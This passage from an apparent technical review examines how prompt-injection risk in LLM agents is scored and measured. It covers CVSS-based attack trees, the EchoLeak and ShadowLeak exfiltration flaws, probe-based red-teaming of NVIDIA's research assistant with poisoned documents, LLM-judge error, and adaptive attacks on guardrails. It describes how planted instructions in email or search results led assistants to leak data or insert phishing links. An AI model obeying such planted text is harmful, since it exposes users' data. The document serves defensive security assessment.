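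Some of these translations fit the metrics poorly. FIRST reserves high privileges for attackers who already have significant control over the component, such as administrator access. Multi-factor authentication makes a clinician's account harder to steal, but an attacker who steals it doesn't need administrator access. Yet every move from low to high privileges cuts E by 56%, more than any other kind of change in the table.

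Like logging, prompt monitoring does not change E, because a malicious clinician can submit a harmful prompt just as easily while someone is watching. A team that wants to include monitoring in the tree could use a related design, the attack countermeasure tree, which according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) treats detection and mitigation as different events.

But the boundary is not always clear. Nagaraja and Bahsi change the complexity metric for short-lived session tokens because they leave less time for an attack. They make no change for frequent rotation of API keys, on the grounds that it shortens the time an intruder has without adding effort. Both controls make a stolen credential expire sooner, so it is hard to see why only one should lower E.

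### Saturation at the bottleneck

Nagaraja and Bahsi compare four ways of combining these controls:

| Controls | E, preconditions | E, execution | E, path | Base score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 High | – |
| Protect users' computers only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 Medium | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 Medium | 2–3 |
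| Prompt guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 Medium | 1–3 |
| Harden all five and add human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 Medium | 2–4 |

Protecting users' computers lowers that step's score from 3.89 to 1.62, but the combined score for the preconditions falls only to 2.84, because the attacker can still steal a login or be a malicious user. Even perfect protection of the computers would not lower it further. Hardening any one of the other four preconditions instead would not lower the combined score, because the 3.89 route would still be open.

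Human approval has no effect in the last row for a similar reason. It lowers the execution step from 2.22 to 1.62, but the hardened preconditions already limit the path to 1.62. This depends on the order in which the measures are added. If the hospital had started with prompt guardrails and left the preconditions alone, adding human approval would have lowered the path from 2.22 to 1.62, and hardening the preconditions afterwards would have had no effect.

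Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as useful because it helps a team avoid paying for a redundant second control. They still recommend human approval as a fail-safe. The zero gain, however, comes from the minimum rule. In a probabilistic graph, which multiplies the chances of success at successive stages, a reviewer who stopped half of the remaining attacks would halve the path's success rate, no matter how well the hospital had protected its logins and laptops. An unchanged path score of 1.62 is therefore not enough reason to drop the reviewer.

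In a second branch, the attacker manipulates the orchestrator. Hardening all the preconditions gives the path a score of 1.62, and so does hardening the execution step alone. The execution controls do better than prompt guardrails because they include signatures and verified identities as well as lists of permitted tasks. Combining both sets of controls again leaves the score at 1.62.

### Cost levels for controls

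The cost levels run from 1 to 4 and cover engineering effort, infrastructure, the load on operations staff, and disruption to users. At level 1, one engineer changes a setting or policy and users notice nothing. Level 2 adds a light service or software library. Level 3 needs work across several teams, often with new certificates or keys to manage. Level 4 is an organisation-wide program. Human approval is at level 4 because the hospital has to keep staffing it.

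The levels only rank controls, so a team can't add them up or divide a reduction in E by them. This limits how well Nagaraja and Bahsi can do what they set out to do, which was to find the controls with the largest reduction per unit of cost. The scenario table gives the range of levels among the controls used, so protecting users' computers, which takes one control, appears as 3, while hardening all five preconditions, which takes six, appears as 2–3. A reader could easily conclude that the larger project is cheaper.

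The levels support some simple choices. Separating data from instructions has a cost level of 1 and by itself lowers the execution step's score to 2.22. The other prompt guardrails in that scenario add cost without lowering the score further, because complexity has no value above "high". If the hospital followed the method literally, it would build separate channels for data and instructions and skip the other prompt guardrails. That might be right, but the scores don't measure whether separate channels stop more attacks than the alternatives.

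### A 43% cut for any guardrail

Moving complexity from low to high always multiplies E by 0.44/0.77, or 0.57, a cut of 43% regardless of what share of attacks the guardrail stops. Anthropic's older and newer browser safeguards, with attenuations of about 0.05 and 0.83, would both get this cut if an analyst judged that they raised complexity. Like the AIVSS mitigation factor, the discount is assigned rather than measured, though it at least leaves impact unchanged.

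The size of the cut depends only on which metric the analyst changes. Human approval on its own would change user interaction and cut E by 27%, to 2.84. A level 1 change to the way the assistant formats its inputs therefore reduces E more than having a person review every high-impact action. This ranking comes from the CVSS weights, and nothing in the hospital case supports it. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* checked how well the formula represents the expert opinion behind it and found a mean discrepancy of only 0.13 points. A formula that matches expert opinion this closely could still be a poor guide to how often a prompt filter fails.

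It is also debatable whether a typical guardrail justifies rating attack complexity as high. In version 3.1, FIRST uses that rating for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control and cannot be carried out at will. A filter that misses one attempt in ten may not qualify if the attacker can keep trying. Nagaraja and Bahsi label the hospital's lower figures base scores, but they are environmental scores because the controls are specific to one site.

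They suggest moving the method to CVSS version 4.0, whose definition of complexity is closer to what a guardrail does. CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*, a machine-readable version of the metric, defines complexity by the measurable actions an attacker must take to get around built-in protections. But the metric still has only two values, so the new definition would not distinguish a strong filter from a weak one.

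### Ties and majorities

Nagaraja and Bahsi describe resolving a tie to high complexity as conservative. But high complexity lowers E, so this assumption errs towards understating the risk, whereas a conservative assumption in risk assessment normally errs towards overstating it.

A small example in the paper illustrates the problem. An attacker can use either of two preconditions, both of low complexity, and the execution step scores 2.84. The defender then hardens the first precondition, which leaves one at high complexity and one at low. The tie resolves to high and the execution step's score drops to 1.62, even though an attacker who uses the second precondition faces no new obstacle. Resolving ties to low would have left the score at 2.84.

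A clear majority can produce the same error. Suppose the hospital adds only short-lived tokens and endpoint protection. Three of the five preconditions now have high complexity, so the execution step's score falls to 2.22, and the path's score falls to 2.22 too. But neither control affects a malicious user, who has a valid login and a working computer. Scored separately, that user's path is min(2.84, 3.89) = 2.84. The branch therefore scores lower than one of its routes, which contradicts the rule that an attacker picks the easiest option.

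The rule can even lower the score when an analyst finds more ways to attack. With no controls, four preconditions have low complexity and one has high complexity. Adding three more high-complexity routes to the tree would create a tie and lower the base score from 7.5 to 5.9.

A simple fix is to score each precondition together with the execution step, using that precondition's own complexity, and then take the highest of the resulting path scores. This would avoid the errors above and leave the path scores unchanged in all four published prompt-injection scenarios.

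### Clustering near 7.5

Before any controls are applied, 13 of the 15 branches across the three trees have a base score of 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting the web session (5.9) and flooding the assistant with prompts (6.5). A hospital could not use these scores to decide which of the 13 to fix first.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar lack of variation when they rated 56 attacks on language models. Three language models proposed the ratings and the researchers reviewed them. Nagaraja and Bahsi expected whole paths to differ more than single attacks. They attribute the clustering to two modeling choices. Most of the attacks they consider work over a network without special conditions, and each goal involves the total loss of just one of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

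The rules for combining steps into a tree probably also remove some of the variation in the individual scores. The five preconditions for prompt injection range from 2.07 to 3.89, but only the maximum, 3.89, is kept. When several flaws could represent a step, choosing the most exploitable one also pushes scores upward.

Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that high and similar scores are to be expected because the method is for early design, when there is no system to test and no mitigation in place. They add that the absolute score matters less than how far it falls when a team adds controls, and where in the tree the weakness lies. They warn against treating two branches with a score of 7.5 as equivalent, because the branches may need entirely different repairs.

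The first reply is reasonable. A design team has to decide where to put its controls before it can run attacks, and a documented estimate that others can dispute is better than an unexplained one. The second is only partly convincing. The tree helps a team see that protecting laptops is of limited use while logins remain easy to steal, but the fixed weights determine how far the score falls. For prompt guardrails, the fall is 43% of E before anyone has chosen or tested a product.

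Expert review could catch some of the doubtful stand-ins and metric changes. Nagaraja and Bahsi left validation by clinicians and security practitioners to future work in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a companion paper that rated the same hospital risks by likelihood and impact. Once the hospital has a prototype, it can also run attacks with each guardrail off and on. It could then keep the tree, but it would need a different measure of exploitability, because E can't take a measured success rate as an input.

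## Vulnerability records for products that already have filters: EchoLeak

Some public vulnerability records, like those Nagaraja and Bahsi used as stand-ins, concern AI products that already had guardrails when someone found the flaw. One example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email, files and other company content. The attack worked even though Copilot had a filter against prompt injection and restrictions on its output.

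An outsider could send an email that led Copilot to retrieve other company data and pass it to the attacker, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains. The recipient didn't have to do anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, told customers they had nothing to install and knew of no attacks on them, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

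### Two scores for one flaw

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a base score of 9.3 under CVSS version 3.1, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces both records:

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
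| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality loss | High | High |
| Integrity loss | Low | None |
| Availability loss | None | None |
| Exploitability sub-score | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact sub-score | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Base score | 9.3 Critical | 7.5 High |

The two scorers agree on every exploitability metric but disagree on integrity and scope. Scope is "changed" when a flaw in one component affects resources that a different security authority controls. Changing only the scope raises NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding a low integrity loss raises it to 9.3.

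Neither record includes reasons for these choices, and either scope value is defensible. FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application. A user's mailbox and files exist independently of Copilot, which supports Microsoft's choice, but Microsoft also controls access to all of them, which supports NVD's. NVD's integrity value is closer to the official description, which mentions only information disclosure.

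Microsoft's record also includes temporal metrics, which adjust a score for circumstances that change over time. They indicate that exploit code was unproven, that an official fix existed and that Microsoft had confirmed the flaw. Together they lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1. The official fix lowers it by only 5%, which is reasonable for installed software that many customers have not yet updated but makes little sense for a hosted service, where one fix protects every customer at once.

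The same database has a similar problem with its forecast from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, long after the fix, GCVE still listed EchoLeak's EPSS score as 7.2%, higher than about 94% of scored flaws. A team that prioritized flaws by either number could rank one that no longer exists near the top.

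### Low attack complexity and Copilot's filters

Both scorers rated attack complexity as low even though Copilot had filters, which is consistent with the CVSS 3.1 rules. Base scores assume that the attacker knows the default defenses, so FIRST rates complexity as low if the attack then succeeds repeatably. The work of finding a way past the filters doesn't count, because the scorer also assumes that the attacker has already found the flaw.

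A low complexity rating is therefore very weak evidence of how well the filters work in general. If Aim Security's attack worked every time, it would get that rating whether Copilot's injection filter stopped 99% of ordinary attacks or none. Like the incident counts behind OWASP's top ten, the record leaves out the attempts that the filter blocked, so nobody can calculate an attack success rate or an attenuation from it.

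EchoLeak's exploitability sub-score is 3.89, which the records round to 3.9. This is the maximum, and it matches the score of the invoice agent with no filter, but the EchoLeak attack worked against a product that had a prompt filter. An analyst who uses EchoLeak as a stand-in for a flaw in a new design with a prompt filter would therefore need evidence that the new filter is better than Copilot's was before lowering the score, whether by the hospital method's 43% or by any other amount.

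EchoLeak also complicates the rough match between base scores and inherent risk. The base score covers the product as shipped, including its default defenses, so Copilot's score already reflects the risk left after Microsoft's own filters. It reflects inherent risk only with respect to controls that a customer adds. FIRST describes the base score as a worst case in an unmitigated environment but acknowledges that it draws no hard line between a product's intrinsic features and its mitigations. An analyst has to draw that line before crediting a filter, or they may count the same filter twice, once in the base score and again as a mitigation.

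### Attack complexity in version 4.0

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) deals with built-in protections more directly. Attack complexity is high when an attack must evade or circumvent security measures that would otherwise hinder it. A separate metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that exist for other reasons, such as a race condition, where the attack works only if two events happen in the right order.

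A high complexity rating seems the better fit for EchoLeak, since this definition depends on whether the attacker has to evade a security measure. The attack had to get past an injection filter. The argument for a low rating is that version 4.0 keeps the rule about repeatable success and reserves "low" for attacks that need no target-specific circumvention. An attack that worked on one Copilot customer might have worked on many others unchanged. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also judged that attackers could automate exploitation of EchoLeak, as GCVE shows. The official records contain only version 3.1 scores, so Microsoft and NVD have not had to settle the question there, and neither score could be the starting point for AIVSS, which requires version 4.0.

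The new definition still does not fit well with a filter that fails some of the time. FIRST assumes that an attacker who does nothing to overcome the protections will always fail, but a prompt filter may let an ordinary attack through by chance. Version 4.0 does cover attacks that succeed only occasionally, under the attack requirements metric. A prompt filter's occasional failures would fit there, but that metric excludes conditions whose main purpose is security, which belong under attack complexity.

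FIRST also excludes the number of attempts from attack complexity. If a filter forces an attacker to try 50 times instead of once, the extra attempts don't justify rating complexity as high.

Changing both metrics does not solve the problem either. Version 4.0 puts attack complexity and attack requirements in one group with two levels, and changing either one moves a flaw to the less severe level. In FIRST's example of a server behind a firewall and an intrusion prevention system, the score stays at 7.7 when the analyst also changes attack requirements.

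### Rescoring EchoLeak for an added control

Operators have to make environmental adjustments themselves. NVD publishes base scores and supplies a calculator, but it doesn't know what each organisation has installed.

Suppose a firm used Copilot before the fix and had its own filter check each incoming email before Copilot could read it. The filter is specific to the firm, so it belongs in the environmental metrics. The closest precedent is an intrusion prevention system. FIRST lets an analyst change modified attack complexity from low to high because of such a system if the analyst has validated it against the flaw in question. For the email filter, the analyst would need to run the EchoLeak attack against it. A supplier's general claim that the filter detects prompt injection would not be enough.

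If the filter passes, exploitability falls from 3.89 to 2.22, as it did for the invoice agent. The rest of the calculation, with no temporal adjustments, depends on whose record the firm starts from:

| Step | Microsoft's record | NVD's record |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Modified exploitability | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Modified impact | 4.71 | 3.60 |
| Sum | 6.94 | 5.82 |
| Multiplier for changed scope | 1.08 | none |
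| Environmental score, rounded up | 7.5 High | 5.9 Medium |

With the extra filter, Microsoft's score for EchoLeak falls to 7.5, the same score NVD gave it without the filter. The disagreement over scope and integrity therefore changes the score as much as the filter does. A firm that takes some scores from suppliers and others from NVD could rank a well-protected flaw above an unprotected one only because the scores came from different sources. It should use one source of base metrics throughout.

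The environmental metrics can also raise a score. A law firm might set its confidentiality requirement to high because a leak of client files could be catastrophic. Starting from Microsoft's record, the score with the email filter is then 9.0, or Critical. The filter's effect on the attacker is unchanged, so exploitability is still 2.22.

The firm should record exploitability separately because a control can lower the overall score without making the attack any harder. If the firm had no email filter but kept all sensitive material out of Copilot's reach, an analyst could reduce the modified confidentiality loss from high to low. With the ordinary confidentiality requirement, Microsoft's score of 9.3 would fall to 7.2, slightly further than with the filter. But exploitability would stay at 3.89, because this control, like the invoice agent's payment cap, only limits the damage.

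The firm also has to check that a control covers the route the data would take. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The data left from the service's own servers, so monitoring on the customer's computers and network could miss it, and a firewall around the customer's office would not have justified changing the score.

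FIRST recommends documenting such changes, perhaps with management approval, where auditors may examine them. For an AI filter, the entry should also include the test date and the versions of the filter and the model, because an update to either could change the result.

### VEX statements and inline mitigations

A supplier can go further than lowering a score and declare that a flaw does not affect its product. It does this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable notice that lists a particular product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation for a particular known flaw. A supplier that chooses "not affected" can select from a short list of standard justifications. One is that the product does not contain the vulnerable component. Another is that inline mitigations already exist, meaning that protections built into the product prevent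 an attacker from exploiting the flaw.

Ordinary software products contain many third-party components, and a scanner that matches a list of components against a vulnerability database reports every known flaw in them. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 95% of these flaws are not exploitable in the finished product. The paper also notes that after a serious flaw was discovered in Log4j, a widely used logging library, security teams spent a great deal of time checking systems on which attackers could not exploit it. A reliable VEX status of "not affected" saves customers from doing such checks.

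GCVE includes a VEX entry for EchoLeak from the software company Red Hat, which lists one product as known not to be affected. The summary gives no justification, but the likely one is that the product doesn't contain Copilot. That kind of claim is easy to state as a yes or no, because a component is either present or absent.

### Filters that fail some of the time

An inline mitigation can support an equally firm claim if it blocks every attempt by design. Suppose a flaw in the invoice agent lets an attacker redirect payments to a new account, but the payment tool can pay only accounts on a fixed list that the agent cannot edit. The supplier can inspect and test that rule, and it works the same way however the attacker words the planted instructions. "Not affected" is then reasonable for this flaw, as long as there is no other way to reach the payment system.

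A prompt filter rarely supports that claim. If a filter stops 95% of the attacks on the invoice agent, $1.50 of its $30 inherent risk per task remains. A second flaw, with no filter in front of it, has a risk of $1 per task, so the firm should repair the first flaw first. But if the supplier declares the product not affected because of the filter, the first flaw disappears from the firm's list and the second takes its place. That order would be right only if the filter stopped more than about 97% of attacks, and a VEX status cannot record that percentage. The effect is the same as MAESTRO's effective risk of zero, except that the supplier makes the decision and the customer may never see the flaw.

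A supplier's VEX statement that its filter always blocks the published attack on one known flaw could be true and still mislead customers, because filters that stop a fixed set of attacks often fail against revised ones. Copilot's built-in protections looked like inline mitigations until Aim Security got past them with EchoLeak. Radanliev and colleagues also note that VEX describes only vulnerabilities that already have an identifier, and a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions usually has none.

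Radanliev and colleagues instead criticise VEX because suppliers usually issue statements without verifiable evidence from the running system. Their alternative combines an inventory of an AI system's parts with records of which parts ran and which security policies the system enforced. In tests on about 10,000 component entries in synthetic agent systems, it produced up to 42% fewer false alarms than matching component lists against known flaws. Its precision was 0.96 and its recall 0.92, so about 4% of the flaws it called exploitable were not, and it missed about 8% of those that were. The researchers present this as evidence that the approach is feasible and don't claim the same accuracy for real deployments.

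Evidence of this kind would show if a supplier had claimed credit for a filter it had switched off, but not what share of attacks gets through a filter that is on. Measuring that share requires attacking the system repeatedly. Until a supplier has a control that blocks the attack by design, it is safer to mark the product as affected and publish the filter's measured failure rate with the notice, along with the attacks and software versions used in the test. Customers could then use that rate in their own estimates of node risk.

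## Measuring risk node by node: NVIDIA's research assistant

When an attack on a whole agent fails, testers often can't tell which component stopped it. Ghosh and colleagues, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, addressed this in November 2025 by inserting hostile text between two of an agent's components and scoring what the later components did with it.

The agent was NVIDIA's open-source AI-Q Research Assistant, which writes a report based on a user's question and uploaded documents. It turns the question into search queries, retrieves passages from the documents and the web, summarises them, refines the summary with further searches, and formats the result. It always follows these steps in the same order, which makes the risk measurements easier to interpret. An agent that chooses its own tools could behave quite differently.

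### Injection and evaluation probes

Suppose a tester adds a poisoned document to the collection to see whether it can make the assistant put a phishing link in its report. If no link appears, the search may have missed the document, the software that ranks passages by relevance may have placed it too low, or the model may have read the planted text and ignored it. Only the last of these would be evidence that the model resists the attack.

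An injection probe rules out the first two explanations. It adds the hostile text to the retrieved passages before they reach the model, as if the search had found that text. Evaluation probes then check the output of each later node for signs that the attack worked.

```
user's question          <- injection probe (direct attacks)
      |
search of documents and web
      |                  <- injection probe (indirect attacks)
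first summary            -> evaluation probe
      |
refinement               -> evaluation probe
      |
final report             -> evaluation probe
```

Each scenario specifies the injection point, the evaluation points, the attacker's goal and the scoring rule. The attack text is separate, so a tester can try many texts in one scenario or repeat the scenario after changing a node.

NVIDIA's *nat.middleware.red_teaming.red_teaming_middleware* documents an injection probe that developers can attach to the input or output of any function in an agent. They can also limit how many times the probe inserts its text. This limit matters when an agent searches more than once, because a second injection during refinement would make that step look weaker than it is when the text arrives only once.

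Deciding where to put the probes takes expertise, and Ghosh and colleagues left automating that decision to future work. *MetaPI* (2026) describes one way to automate it. An AI agent studies a harmless run, identifies the actions the task requires, traces the retrieved information each action depends on, and chooses injection points within that information.

The probe guarantees that the hostile text arrives, so its score covers only the attack-success factor in node risk. The analyst still has to multiply the score by the probability that such text reaches the injection point, which should account for any filter before that point.

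Multiplying reach by the probe's result can overstate the risk if the two were measured with different texts. A poisoned document must look relevant to be retrieved, which restricts its wording, whereas a probe can insert whatever text works best on the model. The analyst should estimate reach for the same kind of text the probe used.

### The design of the test

Ghosh and colleagues wrote 22 scenarios. In eight of them the user is the attacker and asks, for example, how to make an illegal drug. In the other 14 the user makes a harmless request and the attack arrives in the search results. Its goal might be to add a phishing link, report false financial figures or insert biased medical claims. The assistant worked either as a medical researcher with 43 papers on cystic fibrosis or as a financial analyst with 92 documents, mostly company reports.

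Human testers wrote the initial attacks, and Lakera's automated attacker produced variants. Each scenario had 21 attacks, and the team ran each attack five times because the model's output varies:

22 scenarios × 21 attacks × 5 runs = 2,310 runs

2,310 runs × 3 evaluation points = 6,930 scores

Every score lies between 0 and 1. A few scenarios use simple text matching, but most use a language model as a judge, which receives the attacker's goal and scores the output 0, 0.5 or 1. In one scenario, the attacker wants a link that contains the user's details. The output scores 1 if the link appears with the details filled in and 0.5 if it appears without them.

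The result, which Ghosh and colleagues call a risk score, is closer to an attack success rate with partial credit. The partial credit makes the mean ambiguous. A mean of 0.5 could come from a node where half the attacks succeed completely and the rest fail, or from one where every attack succeeds partially. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing agents, converts such scores to pass or fail with an adjustable threshold. Raising the threshold from its default of 0.3 to 0.7 would leave the first node's attack success rate at 50% but lower the second's from 100% to 0%.

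The team also published 10,796 recorded runs from this test and a later one on content safety. The recordings include inputs, outputs and intermediate steps, so other researchers can rescore the attacks with a different judge without running them again.

### Mean scores along the chain

| Type of attack | First summary | Final report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect, through search results | 0.38 | 0.17 | −55% |
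| Direct, from the user | 0.42 | 0.44 | +5% |

Indirect attacks lost more than half their effect as the assistant rewrote its summary, even before anyone had added a guardrail. Ghosh and colleagues describe the direct attacks as amplified, but a rise of 0.02 shows little more than that they did not weaken.

For indirect attacks, the paper also reports that refinement reduced risk by 68% and the final step by 65%. These figures do not fit the reported means, because two such reductions would leave a risk of 0.38 × 0.32 × 0.35 = 0.04 in the final report, not 0.17. The percentages are probably the shares of risk that remained after each step, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 = 0.17. The reductions would then be 32% and 35%. An analyst who used the published percentages to model the agent would underestimate the risk in the final report by about a factor of four.

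The scores for refinement and the final report are cumulative, because the injection probes were all placed at earlier steps. The final report's score of 0.17 reflects both what the earlier steps removed and how the final step handled the rest. To measure the final step alone, a tester would need an injection probe immediately before it.

Indirect attacks can be the greater risk even though direct attacks have the higher mean probe score in the final report. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a malicious user, while one in 100 leads the assistant to retrieve a hostile page. Multiplying these rates by the mean scores gives 0.001 × 0.44 = 0.00044 for direct attacks and 0.01 × 0.17 = 0.0017 for indirect ones. If both did equal harm, the team should deal with the indirect attacks first.

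### Prompt instructions at the final step

Ghosh and colleagues then tested a guardrail on four indirect scenarios in which the assistant had been consistently vulnerable. In all four, the attacker wanted the report to include a link or phrase unrelated to the user's question. The team added instructions to the final step's prompt to leave out such material. The mean score in the final report fell by about half, but at least one attack in every scenario still scored 1.0.

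This is an attenuation of roughly 0.5, which an analyst should not apply to other attacks on the same node. The instructions targeted exactly what these four scenarios measured and might do nothing against false financial figures. The paper calls 20 of the 21 attacks in each scenario adaptive because they were tailored to the assistant and the attacker's goal. It does not report that the team revised the attacks after adding the instructions, so the test of the guardrail was static.

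The team acknowledges that it did not measure how the instructions affected the usefulness of the reports. This is a serious gap for a research assistant, whose readers need links to sources. If the instructions made the model omit links in general, including references, its score would improve but its report would be worse. A repeat of the test should include harmless requests and count how many relevant links disappear.

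### Mean or maximum as the node score

The instructions halved the final step's mean exploitability but did not lower the maximum. A team has to choose between the two measures before it can rank this node against others.

The mean is suitable for modeling an attacker who gets one attempt and can't tell which text will work, such as someone who plants a page on the web and waits for an agent to read it. If the tested attacks resemble the ones the agent will meet, and the team has converted partial scores to pass or fail, the mean estimates the share of attacks that will succeed. The team can then use it directly as a factor in the node-risk product.

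The maximum is more relevant than the average over the 21 attacks when a single success would be intolerable and the attacker can keep trying or rehearse on a copy of the agent. Such an attacker will use whichever attack works. Rehearsal is realistic here because anyone can download the AI-Q assistant.

However, the maximum is a poor basis for ranking. In 19 of the 22 scenarios at least one attack succeeded, so most of them would tie or nearly tie. The maximum also depends on the size of the test, so a team could make a node look safer by testing it less. If 3% of runs succeed, a test with 105 runs has about a 96% chance of including at least one success, compared with about 14% for a test with five runs.

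For an attacker who can rehearse, a better score is the success rate of the best single attack. The team averages the five runs of each attack and takes the highest average. The following two invented nodes have the same mean and the same maximum over 105 runs:

| | Node A | Node B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | All 21, each in one run out of five | Four in every run, a fifth in one run |
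| Mean | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Success rate of the best attack | 0.2 | 1.0 |

An attacker who has rehearsed will succeed against node B on the first attempt but only one time in five against node A, so the team should repair B first. Each of the 21 averages comes from only five runs, so the highest is partly luck, and the team should run that attack again and use the new rate.

Existing tools already report much of what a team needs for this. Lakera added similar tests to version 1.4 of NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit, and its *red teaming agentic capabilities in nvidia nemo agent toolkit* says the reports give the mean, minimum and maximum for each scenario alongside the attack success rate. Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart* describes a report that lists the worst results first. That order helps a team find problems, but a team that used it to decide which nodes to repair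 first would be ranking them by the maximum.

### Errors in the automated judge

To check the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Ghosh and colleagues had people score 99 outputs from the final step. The judge gave the same score as the people in 76.8% of cases and came within half a point in 98%. It scored too low in 14.1% of cases and too high in 9.1%. These errors largely cancelled out, so the mean score was 0.27 from the judge and 0.30 from the people.

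Occasional judging errors barely change a mean score, but a single one can set the maximum. If a judge wrongly gives a full score to 1% of failed attacks, a node that resisted all 105 attacks still has about a 65% chance of a maximum score of 1.0.

Judge errors can't explain every maximum in the guardrail test, because two of the four scenarios used exact text matching. But text matching would also count an attack as successful if the assistant quoted the attacker's phrase to warn the reader about it. The judge in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, counts an attack as successful only if it influences the agent's actions or decisions, so quoting the planted text is not enough.

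*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a further reason to distrust a single high score. The researchers attacked chat models, used an automated judge to flag harmful answers, and had people label 6,642 of the flagged answers. People considered only 1,437 of these harmful, about 22%. Four other judges then did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of the same answers. The test was unusually hard because it left out everything the first judge had rated safe, including plain refusals, so it does not show that judges are near chance on ordinary outputs. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each harmful request before concluding that an attack works.

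Judges have agreed with people more closely in other studies. *ASPI* (2026), a study of prompt injection, reports a kappa of 0.905 between its judge and people on whether an attack had succeeded. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the main judge agreed with people on 94.8% of 97 outputs. Both judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, which are easier to match than the three-value scores in the AI-Q test. All five errors in the second study overstated attack success, whereas GPT-4.1 slightly understated it, so an analyst can't assume judges all err in the same direction.

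If people have labeled some of the outputs, a team can correct a yes-or-no success rate for the judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula originally developed for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successful, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failed. When successful attacks are rare, even a small rate of false alarms inflates the judged success rate considerably, which makes a good guardrail look worse than it is.

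The invoice agent's true attack success rate was 30% without a guardrail and 6% with one. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.94, the measured rates would be 31.2% and 11.0%, so the attenuation would appear to be 0.65 instead of 0.8. The model's residual risk would appear to be about $11 per task instead of $6, and the firm would wrongly repair the model before the memory, whose risk is $10. Applying the formula to the 11.0% recovers the true 6%.

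The correction works for a before-and-after comparison only if the judge is equally accurate in both conditions or the team measures its accuracy in each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology exam questions using a single shared estimate of the judge's accuracy. The corrected result favored the worse model with high confidence. A guardrail could cause the same problem by changing how the agent writes, for instance by adding warnings that the judge mistakes for refusals. Human reviewers should therefore label outputs from runs both with and without the guardrail. Ghosh and colleagues do not report separate agreement figures for the two conditions. Their 99 outputs also all came from the final step, so the judge's accuracy on the earlier summaries is unknown.

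### Layered guardrails for content safety

In a separate experiment, Ghosh and colleagues tested the assistant with 2,200 direct requests for harmful reports, 200 in each of 11 categories such as weapons, hate and unauthorized advice. An AI model wrote the requests to resemble legitimate scientific topics. The team compared the undefended assistant with a version whose guardrails were prompt rules at the first-summary and refinement steps and a guard model (a small language model trained to recognise unsafe text) at the final step.

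The attack success rate fell from 24.0% to 3.7%, an attenuation of 0.85. In every category, the attacks also spread to fewer stages of the assistant's work. The paper gives this overall result only for the two guardrails together, so an analyst can't tell how much of the reduction came from each node.

The attacks, goals and scoring differed between the two experiments, so the larger attenuation does not prove that these guardrails are better than the prompt instructions against unrelated links. Content-safety results differed widely even without guardrails. The mean score was about 0.6 in the probe test, where all four content-safety scenarios concerned the same illegal drug, while the success rate here was 24% across 11 categories.

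The choice of judge affected these numbers too. The three candidate judges agreed only 66% of the time, and the team chose the one with the fewest false alarms on a set of human-reviewed runs. The team deliberately did not use the guard model as the judge, because a guard model tends to classify the attacks it has missed as safe and so would have scored many of its own failures as successes.

Ghosh and colleagues report minimal loss of task completion and an acceptable delay, but give no figures for either. They also note that some categories, including personal information and unauthorized advice, may need more layers of defense. An assistant that mainly handles medical or financial questions would probably receive more requests for unauthorized advice than this test included, so its operator should use the residual rate for that category instead of the overall 3.7%.

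## Twelve published defenses retested against adaptive attackers

Ghosh and colleagues added prompt instructions to NVIDIA's research assistant and tested them with the attacks they already had, but a real attacker who meets a guardrail can try something else. In October 2025, researchers retested 12 published defenses with attacks that adapted to them, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The same guardrail can therefore have a measured attenuation near 1 or near 0, depending on who tests it.

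### Two static tests

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, placed extra language models around a chatbot to screen its inputs or outputs. They report complete protection across 400 evaluations, but half of those were comparison runs with the guardrails off, in which 55 attacks succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 200 runs with the guardrails on.

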